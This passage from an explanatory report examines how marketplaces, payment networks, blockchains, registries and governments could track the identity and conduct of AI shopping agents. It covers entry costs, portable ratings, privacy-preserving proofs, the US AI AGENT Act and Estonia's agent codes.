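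### Who pays for each remedy

| Remedy | What an honest newcomer pays | What a cheat loses by starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | The return it could have earned on the money | The stake, if someone proves the fraud |
| Entry fee | The fee | Another fee |
| Hardware anchor | The price of a device | The price of another device |
| Slow trust | Lost business or worse terms for a while | The same again |
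| Tie to a principal who can't be replaced | The cost of the check, and some privacy | Its fresh start, because the record stays with the principal |

**Stakes** are the only remedy in the table that gives honest newcomers their money back. Someone must decide when a stake is forfeited, which is why Friedman and Resnick thought entry fees more practical for an internet whose users often distrusted central authorities. A wrong decision could also take an honest agent's money.

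**Hardware anchors**, as in the strictest version of Drake's registry, make it expensive to create identities in bulk. But a cheat who wants to discard one bad name needs only one new device. If that device is a $30 security key, its price won't deter a $6,000 fraud. In the monthly-income example, it would raise the cost of a reset from $650 to $680. Hardware anchors are therefore more effective against false ratings from Sybil identities than against whitewashing.

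**Slow trust** needs no registry, fee or judge, so suppliers will probably fall back on it. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) studies partners who can leave and start again with someone else, and notes that economists have found it important for such relationships to build up gradually. A valve supplier might limit a new buyer to $500 orders. But Friedman and Resnick show that it is less wasteful for newcomers to give something to established players than for everyone to start with small deals. Payment in advance gives the supplier the use of the money, whereas limiting the buyer to a few valves loses business for both sides.

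**A tie to a principal** is the strongest remedy when the principal can't be replaced. The complaint about the bearings would stay with the manufacturer even if it renamed its agent every morning. Suppliers could also treat a new agent better when they already know its principal. The weak point is the check on the principal. If a new subsidiary costs $500 and passes as a new principal, discarding the record costs $500 plus the value of any business that suppliers withhold from new companies.

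### Do these remedies favour large firms?

All five remedies make entry harder for newcomers, and some directly benefit established firms. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, the established players collect the dues. An incumbent could also lobby for higher fees or longer probation periods in the name of safety, since it has already met those requirements.

Large operators have other advantages. A $2,000 entry fee is trivial for a company with a million customers but may be prohibitive for a student with a useful agent. A $50,000 stake would cost a large company $2,500 a year if it can borrow at 5%, and a small one $7,500 if it has to borrow at 15%. A large company can also use its existing name to vouch for its new agents, so they may skip the probation required of an unknown developer's agent.

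This is a serious objection to high fees and long probation periods, but free entry would also hurt small newcomers. If new names cost nothing, suppliers have good reason to distrust all of them, and small, little-known developers suffer most. Such a developer might well prefer paying a refundable deposit to spending six months with hardly any customers.

The effect of the burden depends largely on whether it grows with the amount at risk. A flat fee is hardest on small operators and does little to deter large frauds. A stake set as a percentage of volume, as in Gatta and colleagues' model, is largest for busy, established agents, which may also have the strongest incentive to cheat. At 6%, an agent that handles $50 of business at a time would need a stake of $3.

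A percentage stake still doesn't solve the valve supplier's problem. The manufacturer wants 30 days' credit because it would rather not pay $18,000 now, and a stake large enough to cover the whole order would make it put up that money now anyway. A bank or insurer could guarantee the payment for a fee, but it would first want to know how the manufacturer had behaved in the past.

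## Moving a record between platforms

Before a bank guaranteed the manufacturer's payment for the valves, it would want to know about the bearings dispute, which is still in the first marketplace's database. Several projects aim to let one platform recognise an agent that registered on another. They could succeed without moving the dispute, because any of four things can move:

| What moves | In the example | What the valve supplier still doesn't know |
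|---|---|---|
| The identifier | The agent uses the same public key on both marketplaces | What the agent did with that key |
| Proof of who is behind it | A credential names the manufacturer | How the manufacturer treated other suppliers |
| A trust verdict | A card network's approval, or an average rating | What evidence the verdict rests on |
| The underlying history | The orders, the $6,000 refund, the complaint and any photographs | Who was right, if nobody has settled the dispute |

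Suppose the first three all reach the second marketplace. The agent signs its valve order with the same key it used to order the bearings. It presents a credential that names the manufacturer and a still-valid approval from a card network. All of this is accurate, but the valve supplier still doesn't know about the refund.

The supplier can at least ask about the identifier, but would find the dispute only if the first marketplace answered questions about that key.

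A verdict may reflect past conduct, but it omits the details. If sellers gave the agent five stars for each of 57 orders and one star for each of three false refund claims, its average would be 4.8. The agent would look trustworthy on a second marketplace that imported only the average.

### The work by Ant, Mastercard and Visa

On September 10, 2026, the three payment companies announced that they had begun work on a shared know-your-agent (KYA) framework. Each already has its own protocol for agent payments. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists three areas of work:

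- **Operator traceability:** a link from each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, which works across networks.
- **Shared certification requirements:** an assessment of each agent against security and behavioural requirements.
- **Continuous monitoring:** regular evaluation of each agent from identity and transaction signals.

Traceability would let proof of who is behind an agent move between networks. Shared requirements would make it easier for one network to accept another's verdict on an agent. Monitoring could produce a history, but the companies haven't committed to sharing that history with each other. Each network also still does its own verification and makes its own decisions.

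Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant wouldn't need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. This could save developers a lot of paperwork, but it could also cause trouble if the networks accepted each other's approvals without sharing their refusals.

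Suppose each network mistakenly approves 10% of unsafe agents, independently of the others. If one approval counted for all three networks, the operator of an unsafe agent could apply to each in turn and have a 27% chance of getting onto all of them (1 − 0.9³). The networks can avoid this by making their own decisions, as they plan to, and sharing only the check on the operator's identity.

The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that the Monetary Authority of Singapore convenes. They are building on SAFR, the framework for AI agents in finance that the authority published in July. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR covers what an agent may do, how to assess its actions before they happen, and which records to keep in case something goes wrong. SAFR isn't regulatory guidance, so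 it doesn't oblige the networks to share those records.

Since September, the companies have mostly shown work on identity and authority. At the Singapore FinTech Festival in November, Mastercard and Ant demonstrated an agent buying a coffee, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Singapore FinTech Festival 2026* (2026). Verifiable Intent recorded what the customer had allowed, and Ant's payment platform handled the merchant's side. Thailand Business News' *Mastercard and Ant International Advance Trusted Agentic Commerce in Asia Pacific* (2026), a press release, also presents the companies' progress as a way to verify an agent's identity and authorisation.

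FinWave Japan's *Visa、SFFでAIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備とステーブルコイン送金など4施策を発表* (2026) describes four announcements Visa made at the festival. In one, more than 50 payment companies and merchants will test whether their systems can recognise trustworthy agents and process their purchases. Another links Visa to Ant's Alipay+ for QR-code payments. The joint KYA framework wasn't among the four, and the three companies don't appear to have published it by early December.

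They also haven't promised to share adverse findings. The nearest they came in September was to mention greater "risk visibility across participating networks" and Yang's hope that the industry would draw on data about agents' behaviour and risk. So if Ant cut off an agent after 12 false refund claims, Visa might keep approving it without knowing about the claims.

The networks have a good reason to decide separately, since a mistake by one then doesn't shut an honest agent out of all three. But they could still share the facts. Ant could send Visa the number of claims, the dates and the evidence, and Visa could judge for itself whether they justified removing the agent.

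### The same agents on different blockchains

Because ERC-8004's ratings are public, researchers can check whether an agent that scores well on one blockchain also scores well on another. Xiong and colleagues found 629 agents, 0.4% of all those registered, whose registration files declared identities on at least two blockchains. They then compared average ratings between blockchains for agents that had at least one rating on each of two.

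The rank correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents on both Ethereum and Base. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents rank in the same order on both blockchains, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Neither result was statistically significant. The larger comparison is consistent with at most a weak relationship, but 28 agents are too few to rule out a moderate one.

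This is good evidence that the scores don't transfer, but weak evidence about the agents' conduct. Nearly all 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, so small differences determine their ranking there. The averages combine ratings of different things, and many ratings on both blockchains came from suspected Sybil identities. The agents' owners declared the links between blockchains themselves, so some linked pairs may be different agents.

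The Trustless Agents Plus project aims to link an agent's identities on different blockchains and combine its ratings. Xiong and colleagues think verified links and more reliable ratings on each blockchain should come first, because sharing ratings would otherwise spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the rest. Posting a false rating on Base costs about a twentieth as much as on Ethereum, so if a combined score counted both equally, an attacker could damage an agent's reputation on Ethereum for the price of posting on Base.

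### When people bring their ratings with them

Human sellers and workers also lose their ratings when they join a new platform. Hesse, Teubner and Adam (2021), in *In Stars We Trust*, tested how ratings imported from another platform affect trust. They showed each of 493 people one host on a fictional accommodation site and asked how much they trusted the host. Hosts had a rating on the site, an imported rating, both or neither, and the ratings ranged from one to five stars.

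The researchers fitted equations to the answers, which give these estimates of trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Host's rating on the new site | No import | Imports 2 stars | Imports 4 stars | Imports 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3 stars | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 5 stars | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

New hosts gained trust by importing any rating above about 2.9 stars. An imported five-star rating raised trust in them almost as much as a five-star rating earned on the site (0.60 against 0.64). But a host who already had five stars lost trust by importing a four-star rating. Hosts would therefore want to import only their good ratings.

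Importing ratings can also encourage identity resets. In the table, a host with three stars on the new site and five elsewhere has a trust level of 0.50. If the host closed the account, opened a new one and imported the five stars again, trust would rise to 0.60. Hesse and colleagues estimate that a reset helps only hosts with fewer than about 2.75 stars when ratings can't be imported, but helps hosts with up to about four stars when they can import a perfect rating. The manufacturer could discard its agent's account after the bearings fraud and return with a good rating from a third marketplace.

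These thresholds are rough. Only 24 people saw a host with no rating, and nobody paid for a room. The researchers warn against applying the exact figures to other platforms.

Experiments on other kinds of work also found that imported ratings can help, within limits. Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (2024), in *The duality of reputation portability*, tested 239 people's demand for workers on online labour platforms. More imported ratings increased demand, but by less than ratings from the platform itself. Corten, Kas and colleagues (2023), in *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*, ran an experiment with 180 clients of five gig-work platforms. They concluded that imported ratings may build trust only when the ratings come from the same type of job and the worker has none on the new platform.

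The similarity of the platforms matters too. A summary from the Berlin School of Economics describes an experiment by Teubner, Adam and Hawlitschek in which imported ratings worked better when the old and new platforms had more in common.

It's less clear how far these findings apply to agents. The experiments measured whether people trusted or wanted to hire someone, and an imported rating can increase trust without predicting conduct. Unlike a person, an agent may also be running on a different model when it joins a new platform. And the valve supplier may use software to assess buyers, which could read 500 past orders instead of relying on a star rating.

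The lessons about incentives probably carry over better, because people still decide which records an agent presents. As with signed attestations, an import system would therefore need a way to find bad reports without the agent's help.

### What the numbers mean elsewhere

Even a complete record is hard to use if platforms count things differently. Suppose an agent places 200 orders on each of two marketplaces, and on each it requests six refunds and loses one of the resulting disputes. If the first marketplace counts every refund request as a dispute and the second counts only the disputes that the buyer loses, the agent will have a dispute rate of 3% on the first and 0.5% on the second for the same behavior.

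Some marketplaces for human sellers already import ratings from other platforms. According to Hesse and colleagues, Bonanza converts sellers' eBay ratings into its five-star scores, and its competitor TrueGether also imports written feedback. *Takeaway Trust*, which combined a consumer survey with data from a real marketplace, found that buyers were generally open to imported ratings but concluded that nobody had yet found an adequate way to present them.

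A rating can't be converted when nobody knows what the original number meant. On Base, ERC-8004 reviewers posted 2,946 ratings tagged "trade", all of them 0, and another 957 tagged "miner-vouch", all of them 1. A program that converted these ratings to stars might give the first group of agents the worst possible score and the second group the best, though the zeros may not have been complaints.

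It would be safer to move the facts behind the scores: how many orders the agent placed, what they were worth, how many refunds it asked for and how each dispute ended. Platforms would still have to agree on what counts as a dispute, but not on how bad one is.

The facts may also come from a different kind of task. An agent that has bought 500 boxes of office paper without trouble hasn't shown that it can read an engineering drawing. One solution is to give imported orders less weight. Suppose an agent has caused two disputes in 20 orders for valves and five in 500 orders for paper. If the supplier counts all the orders equally, the dispute rate is 7 in 520, or 1.3%. If it counts each paper order as a tenth of a valve order, the rate is 2.5 in 70, or 3.6%.

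A marketplace could set the discount by measuring how well records from other platforms predicted disputes involving the agents that brought them. Payment problems should probably be discounted less than ordering mistakes, since the same principal pays whether the agent is buying paper or valves.

### Why platforms keep ratings to themselves

In the 1990s, Amazon let its customers import their eBay ratings, and eBay threatened legal action, claiming that it owned the ratings. Hesse and colleagues explain that an established platform might object because sellers who can't take their good ratings elsewhere are less likely to leave, which makes it harder for new competitors to attract them. A new platform has the opposite interest, which helps explain why smaller marketplaces such as Bonanza accept imported ratings.

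Airbnb is one exception, having offered hosts code that displays their ratings on other websites. In 2021, Hesse and colleagues wrote that the EU's right to data portability was not considered to cover ratings, so at the time it was little help to users of other platforms.

Portable ratings might not help newcomers much, because established sellers could also take their ratings to small platforms. A beginner there would have to compete with people who arrive with thousands of good reviews. Fake reviews would also spread to more platforms. Hesse and colleagues suggest accepting imports only from carefully chosen platforms, which would keep out the worst sources but might also exclude honest small ones.

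A marketplace that has expelled a fraudulent agent has no reason to keep it as a customer, and would gain from hearing about agents that other marketplaces had expelled. Fraud findings may therefore be easier to exchange than good ratings. But a marketplace that reports a fraud helps its competitors immediately, and the expelled agent's operator may sue. An exchange would probably have to require members to report their own findings in order to receive those of others.

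### Pseudonyms against shared records

A full history also reveals information that honest companies have good reason to keep private, such as their suppliers and the prices they pay. Hadfield and colleagues' pairwise pseudonyms (4471 for the bearings supplier, 9028 for the valve supplier) protect it by stopping the suppliers from combining what they know.

Someone has to combine the separate records into a shared one. If the valve supplier can read the bearings complaint and see that it concerns the agent it knows as 9028, the pseudonyms have failed to keep those two dealings separate. No technology can both show the supplier the agent's identifiable past dealings and stop the supplier from linking them to the agent.

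However, to decide whether to ship $18,000 worth of valves on credit, the supplier only needs to know whether the buyer has recently cheated anyone and perhaps how much business the buyer has done. Answering those questions reveals much less about the buyer than sharing its whole history would.

### A registry that reveals only a summary

The registry that issued both pseudonyms could collect reports about each and sign a summary for the valve supplier. The summary might show that 9028 has completed between 50 and 200 orders and has one serious finding against it from the past year. The valve supplier wouldn't learn about 4471, the bearings or the first supplier's name.

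If the registry reported exact figures, such as 143 orders worth $1,204,316, two suppliers that compared summaries would see the same figures under both pseudonyms and realise they had the same customer. Reporting ranges instead would make this harder. With five ranges for the number of orders and three for the number of findings, there are 15 possible summaries, so 10,000 agents would average about 670 per summary. But the agents wouldn't be evenly spread, and an agent with few orders and several findings might be the only one with its summary.

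Changes in the summary can also let others link an agent's pseudonyms. Suppose the registry records the bearings fraud on Monday and 9028's summary goes from no findings to one on Tuesday. If no other agent got its first finding that day, the two suppliers could link the pseudonyms. The registry could update all summaries once a week, so that the same change would appear for every agent with a first finding that week. But the manufacturer would then have up to a week to order valves on credit before the warning appeared.

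The registry itself would still have a record of every reported dealing. It could reduce the risk by collecting only findings of serious misconduct, but then it couldn't show how many honest deals an agent had completed.

### A proof of no serious findings

Cryptography could hide even the links between pseudonyms from the registry. One possible design would work like this:

1. The registry checks the manufacturer's identity and certifies a secret number without seeing it, much as the intermediary signed the sealed envelope in Friedman and Resnick's scheme. Each principal gets only one.
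2. The agent's software computes a pseudonym for each supplier from the secret number and that supplier's name. It always gets 4471 for the bearings supplier and 9028 for the valve supplier, but nobody else can work out that the two belong together.
3. If someone investigates the bearings dispute and decides that it was fraud, they add 4471 and the bearings supplier's name to a public list of serious findings.
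4. Before the valve supplier ships on credit, it asks for a zero-knowledge proof that 9028 comes from a certified secret number and that this number doesn't produce any of the pseudonyms on the list.

The manufacturer can't produce this proof, because its secret number does produce 4471. The valve supplier learns that the buyer failed but not which entry on the list was responsible. An honest buyer can pass without revealing any of its other dealings. The main technical drawback is that the proof must cover every entry, so in a simple version the computation required grows with the length of the list.

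A clean proof is only as reliable as the list it is checked against. Suppose 5% of buyers have committed a serious fraud in the past year and no honest buyer is on the list by mistake. If the list includes 80% of the fraudulent buyers, a clean proof lowers the chance that a buyer is fraudulent from 5% to about 1%. If it includes only 24% of them, the chance falls only to 3.8%. In the original example, the manufacturer's agent asks for the valves a week after the account closes, and the investigation might not be finished by then.

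The supplier could also ask for proof that the buyer has no pending complaints, but competitors could then block an honest buyer by filing false ones. As a compromise, a pending complaint could count only if it is above a certain amount and the supplier that filed it can prove the deal took place. The supplier considering the order might respond to such a complaint by asking for a deposit instead of refusing the order.

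A new agent would also pass, because it has done nothing yet. To distinguish it from an agent with years of honest business, the supplier could require a second proof, such as proof that marketplaces have signed statements for at least 100 of the agent's completed orders. This works for good conduct because the agent benefits from presenting those statements.

Both proofs reduce a complicated history to a yes or a no, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as serious. A company with one $6,000 fraud might fail just as a company with fifty would. So if a buyer fails when placing a large order, the supplier could ask to see the file on the finding, including the buyer's own account of what happened. The buyer could refuse, but if every supplier that offers credit asked for the file, a buyer that refused would have to pay in advance.

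## Who would keep the records

The valve supplier can see the file on the bearings dispute only if someone has kept it. The record keeper could be the marketplace or payment network that handled the deal, a public blockchain, an independent registry or the state. The table shows how each would typically work, though a contract or law could change much of this.

| | Platform or payment network | Public blockchain | Independent registry | State |
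|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The company | Anyone who pays the fee | Approved reporters, such as marketplaces | Officials, and firms that register |
| Who can read | The company; others may see a verdict | Everyone | Whoever its rules allow | Officials, and the public if the law says so |
| Who can correct or delete | The company | A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but nobody can delete it | The registry | Officials or a court |
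| Who pays | Merchants, through fees | Whoever writes | Operators, or the suppliers who consult it | Taxpayers, or firms that register |
| What it gains from leniency | Fees from a busy agent | Nothing, but nobody has the job of being strict | More customers, if operators pay | More registrations from abroad |
| What it gains from exclusion | Less competition for its own agents | Nothing, because it can't exclude anyone | Little, unless established firms control it | Control over people or firms it dislikes |
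| If it shuts down | The history goes with it | The ledger survives, but linked files may not | Another registry can take over if it has a copy | Nobody else has the legal power to replace it |
| If someone breaks in | Purchase histories leak | There are no secrets to steal, but a thief can use a stolen key | The links between pseudonyms leak | The links between people and agents leak |

### The company that handled the deal

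A marketplace has the best evidence about the bearings, but it earns money from the buyer's purchases. Suppose it charges suppliers a 10% commission, and one agent buys $1 million of parts a year and collects $30,000 in false refunds. Expelling the agent would cost the marketplace $100,000 a year in commission, while the suppliers bear the $30,000 loss. The marketplace has a financial reason to expel the agent only if it expects to lose more than $100,000 because suppliers leave.

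A company that keeps agents' records may want to exclude even honest agents. Some technology companies object to outside agents because fewer human visitors could mean less advertising revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026). Amazon has changed its code to keep competing agents out, though its chief executive has said he is open to allowing them. If such a company kept the records, it could blame an agent's record for the exclusion, and outsiders couldn't check whether that was the real reason.

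An operator can protect itself against the marketplace closing by collecting signed statements about its orders beforehand. Suppliers could still verify these after the closure if someone had kept a trustworthy copy of the marketplace's public key.

### A ledger with no administrator

ERC-8004 has no administrator whom anyone could bribe or pressure into removing a complaint. However, a supplier that posts a warning has to pay the small fee for posting a rating, even though the benefit goes to strangers.

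Records on a blockchain are public, so the danger to privacy is that someone works out who owns an account. If a competitor discovers that an account belongs to the pump manufacturer, the competitor can read every payment and rating since the account was opened, and the manufacturer can't withdraw them. A stolen key is also harder to recover from than a stolen password. A thief who uses it to control the owner's account can transfer the agent's entry, along with its ratings, to another account, and no help desk can get it back.

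### An independent registry and its customers

A registry that neither buys nor sells parts has fewer conflicts of interest, but its behaviour will depend on who pays it. If operators pay and can choose between registries, the lenient ones will attract customers, as TRUSTe did when it certified websites. If suppliers pay for each look-up, as lenders pay credit bureaus, the registry has a reason to be accurate about bad buyers, but also to collect far more about each buyer than a supplier needs, because it can sell the extra detail.

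One registry would probably come to dominate, because suppliers want to consult the registry with the most reports and marketplaces want to report where suppliers will look. A single dominant registry would have more complete records, but a buyer it treated badly would have no alternative.

The people in such a file usually didn't choose the company that keeps it. Attackers who broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 took data on about 147 million people, most of whom had never been its customers. A registry that issues pairwise pseudonyms would hold a similarly sensitive list, showing, for example, that pseudonyms 4471 and 9028 belong to the same buyer. The August 2026 workshop proposed putting sensitive details in escrow with a neutral third party.

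A registry's closure is easier to plan for. Companies that sell domain names have to deposit copies of their registration data with an outside firm, so that a competitor can take over if they go out of business. An agent registry could deposit its records in the same way.

### The AI AGENT Act: a US registry of providers

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents. The bill mainly concerns competition and consumer protection. Users of an online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month could choose an outside agent to act for them there, and the platform would have to give that agent access.

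The text of the draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out how registration would work:

1. A company that offers or runs such agents registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let it register by declaring that it meets the requirements.
2. The FTC, or an independent certification body that the FTC recognises, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
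3. A certified provider benefits from a presumption that it complies with the law, though others can present evidence that it doesn't.
4. If the provider or one of its agents breaches the duties in the bill, the FTC can remove the provider from the register.

The June draft registers the companies that provide AI agents, although *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) described this in July as a registry for trusted AI agents. A provider with a million users would need only one registration. A seller could learn that a registered company provided an agent, but not who sent it or how it had behaved. The draft does not explicitly require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop reported that they would have to. It would require the FTC to make sure that platforms can verify requests made on a user's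 behalf.

The draft requires a record of conduct but gives the user control of it. An agent must log its actions in real time and show the user the log on request, except for any entries the user has told it to delete. A buyer who told an agent to lie about cracked bearings could therefore tell it to delete the evidence. The agent also owes its duties largely to its user. It must follow the user's directions and avoid harming the user, but the draft lists no duty to be honest with sellers.

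The bill could make a portable track record harder to build. It would stop an agent from sharing data about its user except as reasonably necessary for the service the user asked for, so an agent's provider probably could not send a history of refund claims to a reputation registry unless the user wanted it to.

The closest thing to a public conduct record would be platforms' reports to the FTC. A platform that refuses an agent under its privacy and security standards would have to explain why to the FTC, which would publish the report without personal or commercially sensitive details. A platform could also cut off an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", but one $6,000 fraud might not count as "repeatedly", and the draft doesn't clearly require a report when a platform cuts off an agent for this reason.

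Users, large platforms and agents could complain to the FTC. The first supplier isn't clearly on that list, although a seller with an account on a platform might count as a user. The bill probably wouldn't cover the bearings fraud anyway, because it applies to consumer-facing services and few marketplaces for industrial parts have 50 million customers.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out two other gaps. The bill doesn't decide who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. It also assumes that agents enter platforms through a separate "door", and doesn't cover agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. Most agent orders on Forter's network currently go through ordinary web pages, so the register would miss many agents unless they switched to that route.

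Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan attaches the identifier to the principal instead of the provider. On June 17, 2026, the prime minister backed "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or organisations (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). Each agent would have limited powers. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* gives the examples of only viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment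 or spending up to a set amount.

Estonia's draft law would let a person register an "agent code", which a shared register would link to that person, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The authorities could then check on whose behalf an agent was acting. An earlier plan would have let companies register too and allowed several agents per person. Under the draft law, only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, and the government would assess the results before going further.

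Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation*, a personal commentary, that Estonia's plan extends its existing system for delegating authority and doesn't make agents legal persons, although some headlines suggested that the country was about to give machines rights. Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, has also said that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but wouldn't give agents identities of their own.

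The register would therefore record identity but not conduct. RIA, the state's information system authority, has a separate project, *Reason Reserve*, that aims to verify agents' authority and make their actions traceable. This would help an investigator find out who was behind a particular request, but it wouldn't give the next supplier a history to read.

The code could still be a good place to attach a record. If each person had only one code and couldn't replace it on request, it would resemble Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier. However, if every service saw the same code, its owner would lose the privacy that pairwise pseudonyms provide.

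Ministries and others had 12 days to comment on the draft, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised it, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of feedback calling the draft incomplete and contradictory and warning that it could be dangerous in its current form. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline.

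Cybernetica's main technical objection, as its development manager Arne Ansper put it, is that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. Estonians prove who they are online and sign documents with an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, and Ansper wants agents to meet a comparable standard. If a person authorizes a registered agent to sign contracts but only a weak password protects it, an attacker who once had to steal the person's ID card and PIN would need only the password.

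The cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on November 12, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). It needs parliament's approval to become law.

### NIST's project and the call for "birth certificates"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a demonstration rather than a register. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), proposes building example systems in a laboratory from commercially available products and publishing a guide to what worked. The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

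The project would cover agents inside an organisation, such as those that manage calendars or deploy software. The valve supplier has to deal with outside agents from untrusted sources, which the project leaves to a possible later stage.

The project does cover conduct, through internal logs. Booth and colleagues want to link each action to the agent that took it, and ask how to make the logs tamper-proof. Such a log could help the manufacturer find out which of its agents had claimed the $6,000 refund, but the supplier would have no right to see it. They also ask whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Such a short-lived identity would have the same drawback for track records as a session ID.

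The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. The programme for a November 10 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration as planned.

US intelligence agencies want a common system for their own use. In August 2026, Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said the government had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity across agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) describes what Cossa wants as essentially a digital birth certificate for agents that would be the basis for deciding what each one may do. Like a birth certificate, it would show where an agent came from but not what it did later. Cossa's office planned to start testing tools in the fall.

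### Registers of AI systems in the EU and China

The EU and China have registration rules that predate the agent proposals. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems and the companies that supply them. Since 2022, China has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, and it publishes part of each filing.

Both sets of rules apply to products that many people may use, so an entry, like a record attached to a model, wouldn't distinguish the manufacturer's agent from anyone else's. The filings describe systems and don't include a history of each user's deals. A government could use a similar register to identify agents, but it would still have to decide who could report on them.

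### Would a register let governments watch people?

A list that links agents to people reveals fairly little by itself, but the log of who consulted it could reveal much more. Suppose a person's agent makes 40 requests a day, and each service checks the agent's code with the state. After a year, the state has about 14,600 entries showing which services the agent contacted and when, including any clinic, lawyer or trade union. A government without independent courts could use that log to find its critics.

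The state doesn't have to receive these queries if it issues verifiable credentials instead. A service might then accept a credential for a few hours after it is cancelled, which is probably a risk worth taking for everyday requests.

A government could also register only the agents of companies and public bodies, and exempt those of private individuals unless a court ordered otherwise. Estonia is starting with individuals instead. For track records, it would be better to start with companies, because they place most of the large orders on credit and many countries already publish company registers.

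Another reply is to let people see when officials look at their records. Estonia's data tracker shows people which state bodies have looked at their information. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the government has approved a bill to extend the tracker from 22 databases to about 300, including those that the police and the internal security service use. The minister responsible said the tracker had already helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

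If the tracker covered the agent register, it would discourage officials from looking up a neighbour's agent out of curiosity. It would do less to prevent deliberate surveillance, because people learn of that only after the proceedings have ended. It also depends on the state following its own rules, so it would protect people much better in Estonia than in a dictatorship.

### A single point of attack

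An attacker who could change a register might do more harm than one who could only read it, for example by linking a fraudulent agent to an innocent person or removing a competitor's agent on the day of a large tender. The register's operator could notify people whenever someone registers an agent in their name, and publish a tamper-evident log of changes. These measures wouldn't stop the attack, but the victim would find out sooner.

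An attacker could also knock the register offline. Suppliers would then have to either ship without checking, which would let a fraudster place orders during the outage, or refuse to ship, which would stop everyone's trade. A signed statement that is valid for a day would let suppliers keep trading through a short outage, but they would miss anything added to the register after it was signed.

Splitting the records would limit the damage from a theft. One keeper could hold the links between pseudonyms and companies, while another held the findings about each pseudonym. Suppose each keeper has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the other. The chance of at least one break-in would be about 4%, up from 2% with a single keeper, but the chance that attackers get both halves would be 0.04%.

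This also suggests a way to divide the work. A state or a supervised registry could confirm who is responsible for an agent, since it can check company records. Marketplaces could keep the details of each deal, which they already have. An independent registry could hold only serious findings and be paid by the suppliers who consult it, so it doesn't depend on the operators it reports on. Nobody would have a complete file on every buyer, though the system would be harder to run.

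### Small and open-source developers

Registration could be hard on people who build or run their own agents. Under Warner's draft, someone who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider and has to register. The draft doesn't make clear whether they could use the agent while the FTC evaluated the registration, which could take up to 180 days. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) promises a system "swift enough to approve innovative user services", but that would be a long wait for a student with a new shopping agent.

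A provider is anyone who "operates or offers" an agent, which might include a developer who publishes open-source code for one. That developer could then be responsible for thousands of copies that strangers had modified.

But small developers could also gain from the bill. Platforms can currently shut them out without giving a reason, whereas a registered provider would have a right of access and could appeal a refusal. Fines would also depend partly on how many users were affected, and a person who runs an agent for themselves has only one user. Whether the bill helped small developers overall would depend largely on how simple the FTC made the self-declaration. An exemption for people who run their own agents, with limits on their number of requests, would remove most of the burden.

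### Could established companies take over the register?

Large companies might gain influence through the certification bodies. Warner's draft bars the FTC from recognising a body that gets most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. But a body that got a third of its revenue from each of three large providers would pass this test while depending on them completely. A stricter rule would limit the share of revenue that comes from the industry as a whole, or require certifiers to be paid from a common fund.

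Platforms would also write their own privacy and security standards for agents, and could tailor them to favor their own products. To prevent this, the draft would require platforms to file the standards with the FTC, which would publish them, and to give competing agents access equivalent to what their own agents have. It would also give a provider that fails the standards a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and the right to appeal to the FTC.

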